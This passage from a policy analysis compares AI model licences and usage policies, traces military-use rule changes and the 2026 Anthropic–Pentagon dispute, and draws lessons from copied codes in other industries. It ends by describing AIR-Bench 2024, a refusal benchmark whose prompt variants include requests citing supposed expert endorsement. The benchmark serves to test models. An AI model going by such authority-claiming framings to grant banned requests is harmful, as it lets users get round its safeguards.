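TII's usage policy is the only one of its kind in the table. Its rules closely follow the first five in the Stable Diffusion licence: obey the law, don't harm minors, don't spread harmful falsehoods or personal information, and don't harass people. TII extended the clause on minors to "living beings", which would include animals. It left out the clauses on discrimination, automated decisions, vulnerable groups, medical advice and policing. The UAE has strict laws on religion and public order, but the policy has no specific rules on either. TII had little need to add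 them because the policy already bans breaking the law.

LG's licence for EXAONE 3.5 is more local, since it is governed by South Korean law, but its most important restriction is on commercial use. A hospital needs LG's permission to use the model in a paid service, however safe the service is.

AI Singapore, ELYZA and Maritaca AI each adapted a foreign model to regional languages and had to keep that model's licence. AI Singapore trained the first version of SEA-LION from scratch and released it under the MIT licence. When it switched to building on Gemma and Llama, its users became subject to Google's or Meta's restrictions.

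Sarvam AI built Sarvam-M on a Mistral model licensed under Apache 2.0, so it inherited no usage restrictions, and it added none to its own licence. Inception, part of the Emirati group G42, also released Jais, an Arabic and English model, under Apache 2.0. It put its warnings against hate speech, misinformation and illegal activities in the model card, where they aren't binding. Among developers with no usage policy, most of the models on Stanford CRFM's 2024 list had standard licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, and some of the model cards gave advice on intended use.

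None of the eight licences in the table has a clause written for its region's elections, religions or languages. Eight models aren't enough to show that developers in smaller markets simply import American and European rules. All eight are open-weight, mostly one per market, and a hosted chatbot from the same developer may have its own terms with local clauses. Three of the eight inherited a foreign company's restrictions through their base models, but even if the eight were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

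Chinese policies have many more local clauses than the others in this section, probably because the Chinese government has issued detailed rules on online content for more than 20 years. China is also the only country in this section where companies have copied the government's list of prohibited content almost in full.

### How SK Telecom explains a borrowed licence

Developers in a large company who inherit a licence may ask an open-source office about it instead of reading it themselves. Rules can change when a company summarises them, as SK Telecom's guide to the BigScience licence shows. The South Korean company reduced 13 legal clauses to eight headings with short examples and published the guide on a public website.

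The guide adds several things that the licence doesn't mention, including weapons, self-harm, election manipulation and financial advice. A reader would think that BigScience had named them, though all are plausible concerns and some may be illegal anyway. The guide also gives credit scoring and hiring as examples of automated decisions, while the licence refers more generally to decisions that affect a person's legal rights.

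The guide omits the requirement in BLOOM's licence to label machine-generated text. It also limits the rule on criminal justice to decisions made by the model alone, whereas the licence restricts use in justice, policing and asylum even when a person decides. A developer who relied on the guide could therefore breach the licence by building a tool that helps police predict crimes, even if an officer makes the final decision.

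SK Telecom also describes the duty to pass on the restrictions in two ways. It says in one place that derivative models must have "the same restrictions", and in another that "equivalent restrictions" are enough. The first, stricter version is correct for BLOOM, and the second resembles BigCode's licence.

The guide is most useful to engineers where it applies the licence's abstract rules to specific products. It allows a customer service chatbot but not a fake news generator. A career counselling chatbot needs an expert's review because it comes close to psychological advice. Developers should ask the open-source office about a tool that screens CVs but leaves the final choice to a person.

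A developer who wrote a usage policy from this guide would reproduce its eight headings but little of BigScience's wording. Researchers searching for reused text would miss the connection, and those comparing topics might attribute the additions on weapons and elections to Meta or OpenAI.

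## Limits on military use

DeepSeek and Tencent each banned military use in a model licence and later released models without the ban. Four American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, also had rules against at least some military work and removed or relaxed them between January 2024 and February 2025. Policies can converge in this way without companies copying each other's wording. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic give up two limits it had kept, and Anthropic refused.

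### What four companies changed

| Date | Company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | No using the service to "develop or use weapons" |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | One usage policy for everyone | Exceptions for selected government agencies |
| November 2024 | Meta | No "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | Same text, with an exception for American national security users |
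| February 2025 | Google | No weapons or other technology meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | Oversight in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in the same revision that produced the four universal rules Tencent later drew on. The new policy still gave weapons as an example of harming others, and covered using them as well as developing them. An army officer who used OpenAI's models to plan fuel deliveries would clearly have broken the old policy but probably not the new one. When The Intercept asked about the change, OpenAI said it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, replied that the old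 text had clearly ruled out military work, while the new one emphasized flexibility and obeying the law. By late 2025 OpenAI's policy prohibited "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval", so the company could now approve such work privately, customer by customer.

Anthropic's first exceptions let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. It kept its rules on weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations.

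Meta kept its ban on military use but announced that American defence agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin could use Llama, and later extended the offer to allied countries. It argued that America and its allies would benefit if American open models, rather than Chinese ones, became the world standard. Three days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on an older Llama model. Meta said this use was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to stop it. The ban therefore mainly restrained organisations that comply with licences, such as American defence contractors.

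Google's text was part of its AI principles, which describe what Google itself will and won't do, rather than a usage policy. Google wrote the principles in 2018 after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, in which its software helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. In 2025 Demis Hassabis and James Manyika justified the change by citing global competition over AI. They wrote that democracies should lead and that companies sharing their values should support national security. Human Rights Watch objected that an industry leader was abandoning red lines it had set for itself.

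### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

The fullest account of the 2026 dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

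In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth required similar wording in all the department's AI service contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not the two on surveillance and weapons.

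Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. He defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. That second reason depends on the state of the technology, so Anthropic could drop the weapons limit without contradicting itself if its models improved enough. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

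The Pentagon objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military may carry out. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits, but that officials would have to call the company for permission in real time. This is probably the government's strongest practical point, because a military using a model to help intercept incoming missiles would have no time to ask. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but can't become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

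Lin found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it, so "veto" overstates what it could do. Lin also found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond the usage restrictions.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot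 in good conscience" agree.

### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines, two of which are almost the same as Anthropic's. But the contract permits use "for all lawful purposes", and the published clauses are narrower than the red lines.

| Subject | OpenAI's red line | Published contract wording |
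|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Never directing them | Not directing them independently where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
| Domestic surveillance, first version | No mass surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" |
| Domestic surveillance, from 2 March | No mass surveillance | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" |
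| High-stakes decisions | No automated decisions | No decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same rules |

The weapons clause only makes it a contractual duty to follow rules that the Pentagon already has. If no rule requires human control in some situation, the clause doesn't either. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The department's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and she asked how the department decides what is appropriate. The Decoder likewise observed that "all lawful use" allows wide latitude.

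OpenAI responds that the safeguards don't depend on the clause alone. It runs the models in the cloud, where it can use classifiers to check for violations, and it keeps its own security-cleared staff involved. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't allow. It also says the contract ties the limits to current law and policy, so a later change wouldn't loosen them. But in the published text, only the directive on autonomous weapons has a version date.

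The surveillance wording of 2 March improves on the first version by adding a reference to commercially acquired personal data, which the Pentagon can buy without a warrant. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for incidental collection, where an agency picks up Americans' data while looking for something else.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. An agreement with Oracle brought the total to eight. DW reported that the Pentagon described the permitted use as "lawful operational use". Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters story in Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*.

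At least one supplier, which AP didn't name, got some conditions. AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies* cites a person familiar with the supplier's contract, who said it called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously and required use consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties. Those terms resemble what Anthropic wanted, but a requirement for oversight is weaker than a ban, and the Pentagon must follow the Constitution anyway.

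### What the government did and how the courts ruled

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban prevented contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as their own accounts.

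The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael, who had just called Anthropic a hostile company, emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

On 9 March, Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two procurement laws. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused a law written to deal with sabotage by adversaries. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

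The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. On 25 September it voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. The majority held that the department "had ample support for its conclusion" that Claude posed a national security risk covered by the Act, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

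On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) argued on 20 November that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider boycott and from most of the orders to civilian agencies.

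The two courts also described the government's motive differently. In its April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), the D.C. Circuit called Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses the impetus for the designation. Lin stressed that the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years and threatened the company only after the argument became public. If the D.C. Circuit is right, keeping a use restriction can be enough to get an AI company excluded as a supplier, whereas Lin's account suggests that a company that kept the restriction and stayed quiet would probably have lost only the contract.

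### What public policies leave out

Of the four early changes, only OpenAI's altered the text of a general usage policy. Meta and Anthropic made exceptions to theirs, and Google changed a different kind of document. Someone who compared the four companies' usage policies before and after would therefore miss most of the changes. Even OpenAI's might not show up in a table with one column for weapons, since its policy restricted weapons both before and after.

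Ranking companies by how strict their public policies are can also mislead. In the November 2025 comparison by Davidson and colleagues, only Anthropic and OpenAI, of five companies, banned weapons development, so they looked the strictest. Both already had Pentagon agreements. Anthropic's terms for that work were looser than its public policy, and OpenAI's policy allowed it to approve national security uses case by case. The study accurately described the rules for ordinary users, but it couldn't show what the companies allowed their largest government customer to do.

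A contract may also be stricter than the public policy. Google had no mark for weapons in that comparison, but it could be the company whose contract requires human oversight. Outsiders can't tell, because only one of the nine companies, OpenAI, has published much of its contract language. Anthropic's two limits are on record largely because it sued. In July, Warren asked the Pentagon for all eight contracts. She also asked whether their terms were identical and whether the Pentagon had offered any of those companies wording it had refused to Anthropic.

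This secrecy makes it hard to tell whether military terms are converging or diverging. The eight suppliers may all have signed the same clause, or "lawful operational use" may cover eight quite different agreements. The public policies show what companies require of ordinary customers, but their military clauses are best read as default terms that a government may be able to negotiate away.

### Pressure, imitation or a change of view

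The pressure on Anthropic in 2026 was coercive, as Hegseth set a deadline and named the penalties. Most of his leverage came from the threat to Anthropic's business with other customers. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, while Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with questions and doubts about the measures.

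Coercion explains the earlier changes less well, since there is no public sign that anyone threatened OpenAI, Meta or Google. But the government was offering work. In October 2024 President Biden told national security agencies to adopt advanced AI faster, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements the same size as Anthropic's. Any company that relaxed its rules to win such contracts was responding to an incentive, which is weaker pressure than a demand from someone it already depended on.

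There is some evidence for imitation. Four large companies loosened their rules within 13 months, and no law required it. But they changed different documents and used different wording, and all were competing for the same customer. Seeing a rival win defence contracts can make a company want them too, whether or not it is uncertain about what good policy is.

By 2026, rivals' decisions had become part of the pressure on Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Warren cites a news report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to give in. Each company that accepted "all lawful uses" made it easier for the Pentagon to insist on the same term with the next. OpenAI may have intended to help, since it asked the government to offer the same terms to every laboratory and opposed Anthropic's designation.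 But its agreement gave the Pentagon an alternative on the day of the deadline.

The companies say their views changed. OpenAI cited defensive cybersecurity, Meta competition with China, and Google leadership by democracies. These reasons may be sincere, and a blanket ban on military use does rule out harmless work such as translating manuals, but a company that only wanted the contracts would give the same reasons. The limits a company keeps when they become expensive are better evidence of its motives. OpenAI kept its red lines in a form the Pentagon would sign, and says it had earlier stayed out of classified work because its safeguards weren't ready. Meta and Google haven't faced a comparable public test.

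### How far Anthropic departed from the others

Two days before Amodei publicly refused to drop Anthropic's two limits on military use, Hegseth had named the penalty for keeping them, so the company knew roughly what it was risking. Any company can easily publish a ban on autonomous weapons, but one that didn't care about the ban would have little reason to keep it under that threat. The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic meant these two limits, though it is very little evidence about the other prohibitions in its usage policy.

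Anthropic also benefited when users rallied behind it and pushed the Claude app past ChatGPT to the top of the App Store, according to The Decoder. Consumers and the Pentagon rewarded opposite choices, which fits Beckert's argument that the same pressures can also make organisations diverge. A company that sells mostly to one of them will find it easier to follow that customer's preferences.

Anthropic's disagreement with the other companies was narrower than the publicity suggested. Like them, it works with the military and was willing to drop most of its restrictions, and OpenAI has nearly the same two red lines. But Anthropic would not accept the law as the outer limit on what its customer may do.

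The Pentagon's suppliers became more alike despite Anthropic's refusal. All eight companies on the May list accepted lawful use as the general standard, and Anthropic, the one company that publicly refused, is not on it. This is the selection effect mentioned at the start. The exclusion isn't complete, however. Lin noted news reports that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, and NASA began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

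The same standard may soon reach companies that do no military work. An analyst quoted in an article on longform.social says the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, is moving to put "any lawful use" terms across federal AI contracts. Contractors that build on other companies' models would then need those companies to allow every lawful use. This would be a pass-through clause in reverse, with the customer's terms removing restrictions from its suppliers' policies.

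## Copied codes and policies in other industries

Few use restrictions are ever tested as hard as Hegseth tested Anthropic's, so outsiders seldom learn which rules a company is serious about. Researchers studying some other industries have found this easier to check. American chemical plants, for example, have to report their toxic emissions, so anyone can compare those reports with what the owners promised. Studies of ethics codes, pollution, hospital management and government bonds give some idea of when a shared policy goes with better conduct.

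### Ethics codes after Enron

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, and new rules led listed American companies to provide a code of ethics. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates them, let each company decide the content of its code because it believed codes "do, and should, vary from company to company". The EU's AI Act treats usage policies in much the same way.

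Companies often had similar codes. In 2004, the codes of 75 American companies in five industries contained a lot of unoriginal text. Much of it was vague, and companies often worded it to limit how far the code constrained them. One chief executive told an employee to find out what other companies were doing and put together something similar. In 2008, many companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, shared sentences in their codes, and a few had essentially identical codes.

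Some of this copying is ordinary legal work. Legal departments often oversee the codes, and lawyers normally reuse standard wording from document collections. *Living up to your codes?*, a paper on ethics codes and the cost of capital, also mentions companies that copied their codes from industry associations. Matching a competitor's wording means little in a rule on insider trading, which has to follow the law's terms, but it is harder to justify in a statement of the company's own values.

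The sections on financial reporting were an exception. They contained boilerplate too, but they gave employees concrete guidance and required honest accounts. Companies apparently saw the scandals as accounting frauds and wrote most carefully about that subject. Anthropic's long rules on hacking, which it wrote after criminals misused Claude, fit this pattern fairly well.

It is much less clear whether the codes changed anyone's behaviour. *Living up to your codes?* cites a 2008 review by Kaptein and Schwartz of 79 empirical studies. Codes were effective in 35% of the studies, the relationship was weak in 16%, there was no significant relationship in 33%, and results were mixed in 14%. This tally gives a small, poor study the same weight as a large, careful one. It also doesn't separate copied codes from original ones, so it can't show whether copying makes a code less effective.

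The wording of a company's code correlates with its reputation. In a comparison of 347 S&P 500 companies' codes from 2008 and 2019, companies whose codes used more words such as "respect" and "trust" were more likely to be on the Ethisphere Institute's list of the most ethical companies. But Ethisphere has probably read the codes of the companies it rates, so its ratings aren't independent evidence of how those companies behave.

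### A chemical industry promise without penalties

The chemical industry offers a better test because its emissions are on record. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

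The programme required certain actions of its members but set no targets for results. For instance, a company had to keep reducing waste, but could in theory comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for failing to comply.

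*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether members nevertheless became cleaner more quickly than other chemical companies. Its data came from the US government's register of toxic releases and covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They first calculated each plant's emissions as

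*E* = Σ *w* × *e*

where *e* is the number of pounds of a chemical that the plant released and *w* is a weight for how toxic the chemical is. A pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated *E*\*, the normal emissions for a plant of that size in that part of the industry, and scored the plant on the difference, *E* − *E*\*. Without this step, a large company would look dirty merely because it made more chemicals.

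Companies were more likely to join if they were dirtier, larger or better known. After joining, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation a year. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That method can detect an effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Overall, the study found no visible benefit for members' emissions and only weak evidence that the programme did harm.

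After 1990, non-members' annual reductions were about 11 percentage points larger than before, but members' were only about 2 points larger. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' and customers' attention to the companies outside it. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions even if the programme had not contributed to them.

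The result has other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than others and so looked dirtier at the start. They may also have improved in ways the register doesn't cover, such as preventing accidents. But King and Lenox offer a plausible explanation. They argue that a common programme can work as a "smoke screen", because companies that would have responded to public pressure in different ways now look the same, which makes it harder for outsiders to pick out the worst ones.

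They contrast this with the American nuclear industry's programme, where a government regulator could inspect plants and shut them down. From the two cases they infer that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who can find out what each company does. These could include regulators, private certifiers, campaign groups and the press.

Responsible Care later moved in this direction. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a government report that credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

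### Hospitals that adapted and hospitals that conformed

A company may gain little from a copied policy that doesn't suit its work, even if it follows the policy faithfully. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity?*, examined this using survey and archival data on more than 2,700 American hospitals. The hospitals had adopted total quality management, a method from manufacturing in which staff continually measure and improve how they work.

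Hospitals that adopted quality programmes early adapted them to their own needs to become more efficient. Late adopters tended to take the standard version and gained legitimacy from it. By then, a standard idea of what a quality programme should look like had become accepted, and a hospital that departed from it might have had to explain why.

The same practice can therefore spread for different reasons at different times. Researchers have to look at what each hospital adopted to see the change, because a count of adopters would show only that more hospitals had a quality programme. The order of adoption may not be the cause, however, because early adopters may also have had better managers, who would have adapted the method whenever they took it up.

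### When a commitment did change conduct

American regulators have sometimes asked industrial plants to look for and report their own violations. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out which of the plants that promised to police themselves later complied better.

Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when the plants had made it without an explicit threat of penalties. Plants with a history of violations were significantly less likely to follow through.

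Close inspection and explicit threats can have different effects. Frequent inspections give managers a continuing reason to find problems before the inspectors do, whereas managers who sign a promise to avoid a penalty have what they wanted once the threat goes away. Short and Toffel explain their results by arguing that threats can undermine a company's sense that it ought to comply. Selection may also contribute, because regulators are presumably more likely to threaten plants that were behaving badly.

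An earlier paper by the same researchers examined a self-policing programme run by the Environmental Protection Agency. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) reports that plants in the programme had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators then inspected them less closely. The benefit appeared among plants with clean records, but there was no evidence of it among plants with worse records.

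These results pose a problem for regulators who reward companies' promises with fewer inspections, because close inspection seems to be part of what makes companies keep those promises. Inspecting less may be safe at a plant with a clean record, but it removes a check on plants with bad records, which need it most.

Short and Toffel's results are consistent with King and Lenox's. Responsible Care had no outside inspectors of its own and attracted a disproportionate number of heavy polluters, so it lacked two of the conditions under which self-policing worked.

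### A bond clause that nobody understood

In all these cases, an organisation might adopt a policy to impress someone. But copying can continue for years when it impresses nobody, and even when the copied text is dangerous, as it has in government bond contracts.

Most of these contracts say that the bonds rank *pari passu*, or equally, with the government's other unsecured debts. The clause makes sense in a company's bond because creditors of equal rank get equal shares if the company goes bankrupt and sells its assets. A country can't be liquidated, so even leading specialists admitted they didn't know what the clause meant in a government's bond.

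Elliott Associates, a hedge fund, bought Peruvian debt for about $11 million and refused the reduced terms that most other creditors had accepted. In 2000 a court in Brussels interpreted the debt's pari passu clause to mean that Peru couldn't pay those creditors unless it also paid Elliott its share. Afraid of defaulting on everyone, Peru settled for $55 million, as Bradley, Cox and Gulati recount in *The Market Reaction to Legal Shocks and their Antidotes* (2008). Most lawyers in the field thought the court had misread the clause, but any later fund could try the same argument.

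*The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (Gulati and Scott, 2012) found that more than 90% of the bond contracts issued afterwards made no attempt to clarify the wording, though that was the obvious response. These contracts covered loans of hundreds of millions of dollars, and some of the world's most expensive law firms wrote them. (Mitu Gulati, who worked on the bond studies, is not the Ranjay Gulati of the hospital study.)

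The book's title comes from a lawyer's remark at the start of the first chapter, *A Story of Sticky Boilerplate Begins in Brussels*. The lawyer's firm had a program that let a junior associate enter a few details about a deal and produce a standard contract in three and a half minutes. The lawyer said no one could give small details much attention and stay competitive. Gulati and Scott mostly blame this way of working. Big firms need to complete many deals, and a lawyer who stops to rethink an old clause delays the current deal.

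The lawyers themselves gave other reasons. *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu* (Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati, 2010) drew on interviews with more than 200 of them in New York, London, Frankfurt and Paris. When asked why the clause hadn't changed, about two dozen of the most senior lawyers mostly told stories about its origin. In one common story, lawyers had copied it from corporate bonds in the late 1980s or 1990s without considering whether it suited a country.

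But Weidemaier and colleagues also examined almost 200 years of contracts and found that the stories about the clause's origin were wrong and that lawyers tailored contracts more often than they admitted. "We just copy" was therefore inaccurate for the profession as a whole, though it described what happened to this clause quite well. An AI company's lawyers could likewise edit one part of a usage policy carefully and leave another untouched for years.

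From 2011, courts in New York ruled against Argentina in decisions that resembled the one in Brussels, but Choi et al. (2017), in *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate*, found that meaningful revisions to the clause began to appear only in late 2014. In the meantime, governments issued trillions of dollars' worth of bonds with the uncorrected wording. The International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published a standard replacement in August 2014. This probably helped bring about the revisions, since lawyers could now correct the clause by copying.

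Collective action clauses spread much faster. They let a large majority of bondholders, usually 75%, accept new terms on behalf of all of them. Bradley and colleagues found them in 7 of 181 bonds (4%) from before 2003 and in 111 of 129 later ones (86%). The US Treasury had campaigned for the clauses since 2001, and Mexico adopted them in February 2003. Many lawyers doubted that the clauses would solve the problem of holdouts such as Elliott, and some said that governments adopted them to appease the United States.

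The two clauses are a reason not to judge what people believe by how quickly they change their documents. Lawyers left the equal-ranking clause alone although they thought it was dangerous, and they quickly added collective action clauses although they doubted their value. BigScience's mistaken "disclaiming" survived in BigCode's licence and in the policy for DBRX, and JetBrains's policy still has OpenAI's old rule about dating apps. Neither is good evidence that a company was insincere about the rest of its policy, because careful and well-paid lawyers have left worse mistakes in place.

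Careless editing can be a problem too. *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) is named for flaws that one side can later use as leverage in a dispute. Companies that alter a copied licence in a hurry run a similar risk. For example, if Tencent's reference to Section 3 is a mistake, it could give a large company's opponent an argument that nobody at Tencent intended.

### What to expect of AI companies

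If AI companies behave like the hospitals, those that adopt a usage policy late should adapt it less. To test this, researchers could count the clauses that each company added or substantially changed when it adopted its first policy. They should leave out clauses required by law or by a supplier's contract, because the company didn't freely choose those. They should also compare every policy with the same set of earlier texts. Otherwise, a policy from 2026 would look less original than one from 2022 just because there were more texts for it to match.

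Tencent is an exception to any tendency for later adopters to edit less. It published its list two and a half years after BLOOM's but edited its sources more thoroughly than many earlier developers. One case can't refute a tendency, but it suggests that a company's size and legal budget may matter as much as its timing. A study would have to compare early and late adopters of similar size to isolate the effect of timing.

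Outside monitoring should narrow the gap between policy and practice. If independent testers regularly check whether a company stops people from using its model for fraud, but nobody checks its rule on unreviewed medical advice, enforcement of the fraud rule should improve more. Comparing two rules at one company avoids the problem that careful companies may be more willing to let testers in. The comparison wouldn't work if the company moved staff from the medical rule to the fraud rule, so researchers would need to check whether enforcement of the medical rule got worse.

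Short and Toffel's results also suggest that monitoring should help most at companies that already enforce their rules reasonably well. They suggest too that a company that accepts a commitment only to avoid a threatened penalty should do less to carry it out than one that accepted the same commitment freely. Both patterns would make it harder for governments to improve compliance, because they are likely to put the most pressure on companies with poor records.

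Identical text by itself should predict little about whether enforcement is strong or weak. The evidence from other industries is indirect, because the studies of copied ethics codes measured wording, not conduct. A simple comparison of companies that copied with those that didn't could also mislead. Small companies probably copy more because they can't pay for original drafting, and enforce less because they can't pay for reviewers, so copied text would be associated with weak enforcement even if copying had no effect. A fair test would compare companies with similar budgets, products and model suppliers.

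The bond market also gives reason to expect that companies will drop obsolete clauses in groups. If a standards body or a large supplier publishes replacement wording, many companies should adopt it within months, including those that had ignored the problem for years. If companies were reconsidering their policies individually, the changes would be more spread out over time and the new wording would vary more.

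### Where the comparison is weak

A code of ethics binds a company's employees, whereas a usage policy binds its customers. An employer can train its staff, watch them at work and dismiss them. An AI company may know a customer only by an email address, and a banned user can open another account. Outsiders can therefore learn more about an employer from its employees' violations than about an AI company from its users' violations. Employees' violations are better compared with what an AI company does to find and stop violations by its users.

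That is difficult to measure. King and Lenox could do their study because American law made chemical plants report their emissions, and they thought a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many industries. No public register records how often people misuse each AI model. Companies publish some enforcement figures, but they choose what to count, and a company that looks harder for abuse will find more of it.

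The chemical study also had a large comparison group, since more than 1,300 companies stayed out of Responsible Care. But nearly all leading AI developers have a usage policy, so there are few left to compare them with. Those without one mostly release open-weight models and couldn't monitor their users even if they had a policy. Researchers will have to compare companies that enforce their policies to different degrees, which requires much better data than a list of which companies have a policy.

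Quality management could save a hospital money, so an early adopter had a reason to make it work even if no one was watching. A usage policy seldom makes an AI company more efficient. Early adopters may have tailored their policies because there was little to copy. If so, AI companies would follow the same pattern as the hospitals in the study, but for a different reason.

The bond study applies better to licences for downloadable model weights than to usage policies for hosted services. A bond's terms are hard to change once investors have bought it, as are a licence's terms once people have downloaded the weights, but a company can revise the usage policy for a hosted service whenever it likes. The difficulty of changing a contract therefore doesn't explain why JetBrains kept OpenAI's old rules, though the pressure on lawyers' time still might.

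## Whether companies act on their policies

AI companies have no equivalent of the register King and Lenox used to compare chemical companies' promises with their emissions, so outsiders have to rely on partial evidence. They can test whether a model refuses what its developer bans, look for signs that the company catches violators, read what it discloses about enforcement, and check whether its own products fit its rules. The results don't always agree. In November 2025 xAI's terms had rules on child safety and privacy, and within weeks people were using its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of children and of women who hadn't consented.

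### Refusals in AIR-Bench 2024

In *AIR-Bench 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) turned the 314 risks of the AIR 2024 taxonomy into 5,694 prompts and sent them to 22 models from 10 organisations. Language models drafted the prompts, and people usually edited each one two or three times. In one prompt, a bank's AI assistant has to decide whether to lend $50,000 to a man with a credit score of 720 and an income of $75,000. The researchers also wrote versions in unusual dialects and versions that cite an authority, such as cybersecurity experts who supposedly endorse the request.

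GPT-4o graded the answers. A refusal scored 1, an evasive answer 0.5, and help with the request 0, even if the model added an ethical warning. The refusal rate is the share of answers that scored 1. GPT-4o's grades agreed well with those of human graders, with a kappa of 0.86. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect.)

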